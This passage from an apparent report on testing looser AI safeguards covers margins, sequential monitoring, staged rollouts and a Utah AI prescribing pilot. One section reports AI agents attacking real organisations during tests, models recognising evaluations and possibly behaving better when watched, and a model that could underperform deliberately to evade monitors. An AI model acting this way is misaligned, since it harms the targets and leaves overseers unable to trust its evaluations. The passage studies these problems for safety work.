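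Counting each level of severity separately works only for harms common enough to appear in the data. For more extreme harms, developers need to test what each configuration *can* do, for example by measuring how far it gets in a simulated attack on a company's network. If the light configuration can complete an attack that the strict one can't, equal counts of minor harm don't show that the two are comparably safe.

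### What happens after the study ends

Attackers take time to learn what a new configuration will do. Suppose the strict configuration's harm rate stays at 2.0 per 10,000 sessions. The light configuration's rate also starts at 2.0 but rises by 15% a month as people share techniques. In a two-month study with 500,000 sessions per configuration each month, the expected counts are 200 and 215. The upper bound on the increase is about 0.5 per 10,000, well below the margin of 1, so the light configuration passes. In the fourth month, the true increase exceeds that margin. If nothing stops the growth, the light configuration's rate reaches 9.3 by the twelfth month.

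This would be hard to detect in the study's own data. The light configuration would have about 100 harmful sessions in the first month and 115 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Harm can also jump when somebody finds a way around the safeguards. If this happens on average once every six months, a one-month study has about an 85% chance of ending before the next discovery. A million sessions collected in one month give the same statistical precision as a million collected over six, but are much worse evidence about this risk.

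An early study can also be too pessimistic. Many people probe a new model as soon as it comes out, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and the developer then fixes what they find. ICH E10 illustrates how timing affects a comparison with a trial of painkillers for dental pain, where giving more weight to early measurements favours the faster-acting drug and giving more weight to later ones favours the longer-lasting drug.

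Developers can speed up part of the learning by having professional attackers practise on both configurations before the study. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier periods and then ran new rounds of automated attacks. The old jailbreaks show whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed, and the new attacks are a better guide to what criminals will try next. The attackers need equal time on each configuration, or the one they know less well will look safer. A developer should also report harm month by month and state the period that the result covers.

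### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If this happens under both configurations, the measured difference between them shrinks.

A recent incident shows why a passed test can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking skills. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines Mythos 5's attack on a software project. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

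In the earlier example, the strict configuration gave 60 harmful answers to 2,000 dangerous requests and the light one gave 66. If the model recognised half of the requests as a test under both configurations and refused all of those, the harmful answers all came from the other 1,000 requests, at rates of 6.0% and 6.6%. The upper bound on the increase for those requests is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the full set, so the light configuration fails with a margin of 2 points.

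A third arm wouldn't reveal this problem. The model without safeguards would probably answer dangerous requests whether or not it noticed the test, so the study would seem sensitive enough. Kaur similarly argues that if the model under test hides its behaviour and the known unsafe model doesn't, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. AISI simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than with Petri, the open-source tool the simulation was based on. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models in this kind of test. But Claude models could still tell the tests from real use when asked. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also didn't start any sabotage on their own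 when AISI tested them, but AISI wrote that it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Researchers can count how often models mention a test under each configuration, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that the model does so in ordinary tests.

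A model that believes it is being tested can still behave badly. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In such cases, tests could exaggerate the harm a model would do if it knew its actions were real.

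Live traffic is a useful check because real users' requests are less likely to look like a test. If the light configuration is much more harmful than the strict one in live use but not in tests, test awareness could explain the gap, but so could differences between users.

### Could a critic say this about any result?

A developer whose configuration has passed might object that critics could raise these doubts about any study, so no evidence would ever satisfy them. This is partly fair, because no study can exclude every problem, and a critic who can't describe a result that would count as evidence of safety isn't really criticising the particular study.

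Low assay sensitivity mainly threatens results that show no difference, because a study that finds a clear increase in harm was able to detect one. Test awareness that makes models behave better under both configurations also mainly threatens these results. If a study finds an increase despite such awareness, the true increase is probably even larger. Problems with pooling, severity and time can distort results in either direction.

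A developer can deal with some of the doubts before the main study begins. It can run a pilot with the third arm, the unprotected model, and redesign the study if that model passes. It can give each category of harm its own margin and enough data, so that averages don't hide an increase in any of them. It can also fix the severity scale in advance, choose how long the study lasts and make the tests more realistic. But it can't rule out an extreme harm that is too rare to appear, control what attackers discover afterwards, or yet be sure that models don't recognise the tests.

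Critics who still have doubts should say how large the problem would have to be to change the verdict. In the example with 2,000 requests, the light configuration would fail if the model had recognised more than about 39% of the requests as tests and refused them under both configurations. Researchers can compare that figure with how often the model mentions being tested. If it does so in 30% of sessions, the pass is weak evidence, because the model may have recognised the test in many other sessions without mentioning it.

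## How should a loosening be staged, monitored and reported?

Much of the evidence about a looser configuration arrives only after people start using it. A developer therefore has to run the comparison and the rollout at the same time, deciding every few weeks whether to widen access, wait or return to the stricter configuration. It makes these decisions while watching the results come in, and it usually wants to continue the rollout.

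### Fixing the rules first

Before anyone gets the light configuration, the developer should write down what counts as a harmful event, the margin, the statistical test and the dates when it will check the results. It should also state which results would lead it to widen access, pause or reverse the change. It should then give a dated copy to a party that can't edit it, such as a public registry or a regulator.

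Kaur compares AI evaluation with drug testing before disasters such as thalidomide, when regulators accepted small trials without visible harm as evidence of safety. Regulators later required large enough trials with a registered plan. Kaur adds that before running an evaluation, a laboratory can calculate what it could prove. The developer in the shared-harms example could have known in advance that its study was slightly too small.

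### Widening access in steps

Software companies often release a new version to a random group of users first and keep everyone else on the old one, a practice called *canary testing*. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes how engineers count the errors in each group and block the release if the new version does significantly worse. An AI developer can loosen a restriction in the same way, counting harmful events instead of errors.

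The first step should be small enough that the developer could accept the result if its fears proved right:

sessions in the step = acceptable extra harmful sessions ÷ worst plausible increase

Suppose the developer could accept 20 extra harmful sessions and thinks the rate might rise by as much as 10 per 10,000. The first step is 20,000 sessions. If the rate does rise that much, the strict group will have about 4 harmful sessions and the light group about 24, a difference that would be hard to miss. If both groups have 4, the upper bound on the increase is about 2.3 per 10,000, and the next step can be about 86,000 sessions.

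Software errors usually appear within minutes, but reports of fraud or a break-in can take months, so the developer needs to wait for most of those reports before taking the next step. The developer also can't assume that the bound on harm from earlier users holds for a new kind of user, for example when a programme limited to vetted defenders opens to the public.

### Why repeated checks inflate error

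Suppose a configuration is unacceptable because its true increase in harm equals the margin. If the developer checks an ordinary 90% interval once, the configuration has a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 13% if the developer checks after each fifth of the data and declares success the first time the interval's upper end is below the margin, because each check is another opportunity to pass by luck.

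*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* notes that the false positive rate approaches 100% with unlimited checks. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) shows this with 10,000 simulated experiments in which both groups had the same 10% success rate. An analyst who kept recalculating an ordinary p-value would eventually have found a statistically significant difference in nearly all of them.

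One of the two standard corrections is to use *group-sequential* methods, which fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would, so that the total error stays at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires much stronger evidence at early checks and about the same as the ordinary test at the last one.

The other correction is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that the analyst updates as data arrive. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives the stronger requirement:

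probability that *every* interval in the sequence contains the true value ≥ 95%

The developer can therefore check at any time and stop whenever it likes. The table applies the three rules to a rollout with a margin of 1 per 10,000. The last three columns give how many standard errors below the margin the observed increase must be in order to pass. (The confidence sequence is a 90% one, tuned to be tightest at about 1,000,000 sessions.)

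| Sessions per configuration | Harmful: strict / light | Standard errors below the margin | Ordinary test | O'Brien–Fleming, five checks | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40 / 46 | 1.51 | 1.645 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| 400,000 | 80 / 92 | 2.13 | 1.645 | 2.77 | 2.84 |
| 600,000 | 120 / 138 | 2.61 | 1.645 | 2.26 | 2.78 |
| 800,000 | 160 / 184 | 3.02 | 1.645 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 / 230 | 3.38 | 1.645 | 1.75 | 2.76 |

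The ordinary test passes at the second check, O'Brien–Fleming at the third and the confidence sequence at the fourth. A developer that can commit to five checks should probably use O'Brien–Fleming, a group-sequential method, because it needs less data than the confidence sequence. But it works only up to the planned end of the study, so a confidence sequence suits a team with a live dashboard and no fixed end date.

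### Stopping for harm

Pausing a rollout should require weaker evidence than declaring it safe. A mistaken pause keeps legitimate users on the stricter version for some weeks, while continuing by mistake causes other people to lose money or suffer worse harm. Pausing early also can't make a false pass more likely, since it only removes opportunities to pass.

*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) describes using the O'Brien–Fleming rule to stop experiments for harm, which limits the chance of stopping a harmless one to 5%. For a loosened safeguard, that rule seems too slow to trigger a stop. Suppose the light configuration has raised the rate from 2 to 3 per 10,000. With the thresholds in the table, the developer would stop at the first check only about 3% of the time. If it instead paused whenever the light rate was more than 1.28 standard errors above the strict one, it would pause at the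 first check about 76% of the time. A harmless loosening would then have a 10% chance of being paused at the first check, and a higher chance over several checks.

Lindon and Malek's method lets a developer choose the price exactly. With equal exposure and equally harmful configurations, each new harmful event is equally likely to come from either one. The method compares that hypothesis with an alternative in which any split is possible. In its simplest form, after n harmful events:

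odds in favour of a difference = 2ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1) × number of ways to choose the light events from the n]

If the configurations are equally harmful, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5. When the strict configuration has had 10 events, the odds pass 5 once the light configuration has had 25, and pass 20 once it has had 29. An ordinary test would have reached significance at 10 against 23, but that result would be trustworthy only if the developer had checked the data once. A sudden wave of attacks on both configurations doesn't invalidate the calculation, because it uses only which configuration each event came from. Many events from one criminal would invalidate it, so it is safer to count accounts instead of events.

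For very rare harms, one event can be enough reason to pause. Kaur compares how much a clean result (no harmful answers) and a single harmful answer in a 520-prompt test help distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean result is stronger evidence, but if it is 1 in 10,000, the single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as the clean result.

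A rollout can also pass the non-inferiority test and still show a significant increase in harm, as the study with 400 and 460 harmful sessions did. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing every measure that a change must not damage for both non-inferiority and significant worsening, partly to protect against margins that are too wide. The plan then has to specify what happens when both tests give a positive result. A reasonable default would be to hold access at its current level until someone outside the product team has reviewed the events.

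### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is loosening a legal restriction in stages. The state normally requires a licensed clinician to prescribe medicine, but on 5 October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels to adults with mild to moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages:

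1. For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes out. The state's agreement requires two of them.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot moves forward only if, besides reaching the patient numbers, the AI agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are cases such as pregnancy where it must hand over to a person. The office must also approve each move in writing. Widening takes hundreds of cases, but a single severe adverse event, which must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, returns the pilot to full physician review.

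If 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the rule of three implies that the error rate is probably below 3%. With 500 patients, that bound falls to 0.6%. This may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be weak justification for taking the same steps with a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The 95% benchmark also leaves uncertainty, because if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

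The published terms include no control group, so the pilot can show that the AI rarely makes serious errors but not that it makes no more of them than doctors do. Utah has a partial comparison from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a useful baseline, but agreement among clinicians doesn't guarantee good results for patients.

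Detection also gets worse as the Nolla pilot advances. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and six contain serious errors. Physicians who review every prescription could catch all six, but a 10% sample has only about a 47% chance of including any of them. A fall in detected errors after the second stage would therefore be little evidence that the AI was making fewer errors. Complaints from patients help, since the state requires a full review of any reported adverse event.

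Nolla itself supplies much of the data. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company reports how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. The office says it verifies the key figures, and a physician chosen by the state medical board oversees the reviews. The board had protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic.

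After the Doctronic pilot began, Utah raised the requirement for advancing to the next phase from 250 renewals in total to 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group might have advanced after only a handful of renewals. Tightening a rule midway does little damage to the result, but relaxing one after seeing the data would undermine it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots* shows that Doctronic was still in its first phase about a year after signing, so Utah has not moved it forward merely because time passed.

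### Anthropic's narrower biology filter

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks after the August 2026 change to Fable 5's classifier comes from Anthropic's own tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

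These are sensible checks, but with the announcement Anthropic published no miss rate for either classifier, no count of harmful events, no margin and no interval. The 85% figure measures the benefit to users, not how much more harmful content gets through. The word "generally" could describe a classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests or one that catches 97%, which lets through three times as many.

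Anthropic didn't claim in the announcement that the change was non-inferior. To support that claim, it would need to send the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, to both classifiers and show that any rise in the miss rate was below a margin set beforehand. If each classifier misses 1% of them and the margin is half a percentage point, the test needs up to about 4,900 requests, or fewer if the two usually miss the same ones.

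The company could also run the old classifier silently on live traffic and review a random sample of the requests that only the old one would have blocked. Unless users change what they ask, any extra harm from the change has to come from these requests. If experts read 3,000 of the answers and found none that gave dangerous help, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. But with a million such requests a year, there could still be up to 1,000 dangerous answers. For weapons-related harm, the company would also need evidence about how much Fable 5 can help a malicious user who gets past the classifier.

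### Several small steps

A developer that loosens a restriction repeatedly may compare each version with the one before. Suppose it accepts up to 25% more harm each time. After four steps, the permitted increase is:

1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 2.44

A rate of 2.0 harmful sessions per 10,000 could rise to 4.9 even though the light configuration passed every test. Medical statisticians call this *biocreep*. The remedy is to compare every step with the original strict configuration. With an overall ratio limit of 1.5, the developer would have to stop before reaching a second full 25% increase, because two such increases multiply harm by 1.56.

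Changes to Fable's cyber safeguards accumulated quickly. If "interventions" and "blocks" refer to the same thing, the 60% fall in interventions with Fable 5.1 and the 55% fall in blocks with Fable 5.2 would together leave 18% of Fable 5's blocks. Comparing 5.2 with 5.1 can't establish whether the whole change from Fable 5 was harmless.

The original configuration may no longer exist after a few model upgrades. The developer can rebuild it by applying the original restrictions to the new model and keeping a small random group of users on that version. This separates the effect of looser restrictions from the effect of a more capable model, though both effects matter to anyone tracking total harm.

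### Using a competitor as the baseline

The starting point can also shift when a company measures itself against its rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed AI companies' safety policies as they stood in October 2025. At least six companies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

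Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI argued that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. It set more conditions for lowering them. Among them, the change must not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

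This reasoning is plausible when attackers can easily switch models. But the GovAI brief points out that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may gain from using both models together. Accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed, whatever competitors do. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, often with little information.

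The brief warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases add up to a large one. If two companies take turns loosening and each move adds 25% to the industry's total harm, four moves produce the same 2.4-fold rise as before. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival rules out dropping below the rival in one step, but it still allows both companies to weaken their safeguards gradually. A company that relies on a competitor's weaker safeguards should therefore report two comparisons, one with the competitor and one with its own original configuration.

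### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the verdict, or apply a different margin, from the published results. The developer should report:

- **Counts and exposure.** Give the harmful events, sessions and accounts under each configuration, with dates and model versions.
- **Types of harm.** Break the events down by severity, and separate the kinds that only one configuration can produce. List blocked attempts and damage from refusals on their own lines.
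- **The margin and the reason for it.** Include the date on which the developer fixed it and the total number of extra harmful events it would allow in a year.
- **The interval.** Give the upper bound on the increase whether or not the configuration passed, and compare the latest step with the original strict configuration as well as the previous step.
- **Checks and changes.** State how often anyone looked at the results, which sequential method the analysts used, every pause, and every departure from the plan.
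- **Detection.** Report the share of planted events that the monitoring caught under each configuration, and what reviewers found in sessions that nobody had flagged.
- **Who analysed the data.** Name the people who labelled the events and ran the test, who paid them, and whether anyone outside the company could see the underlying records.
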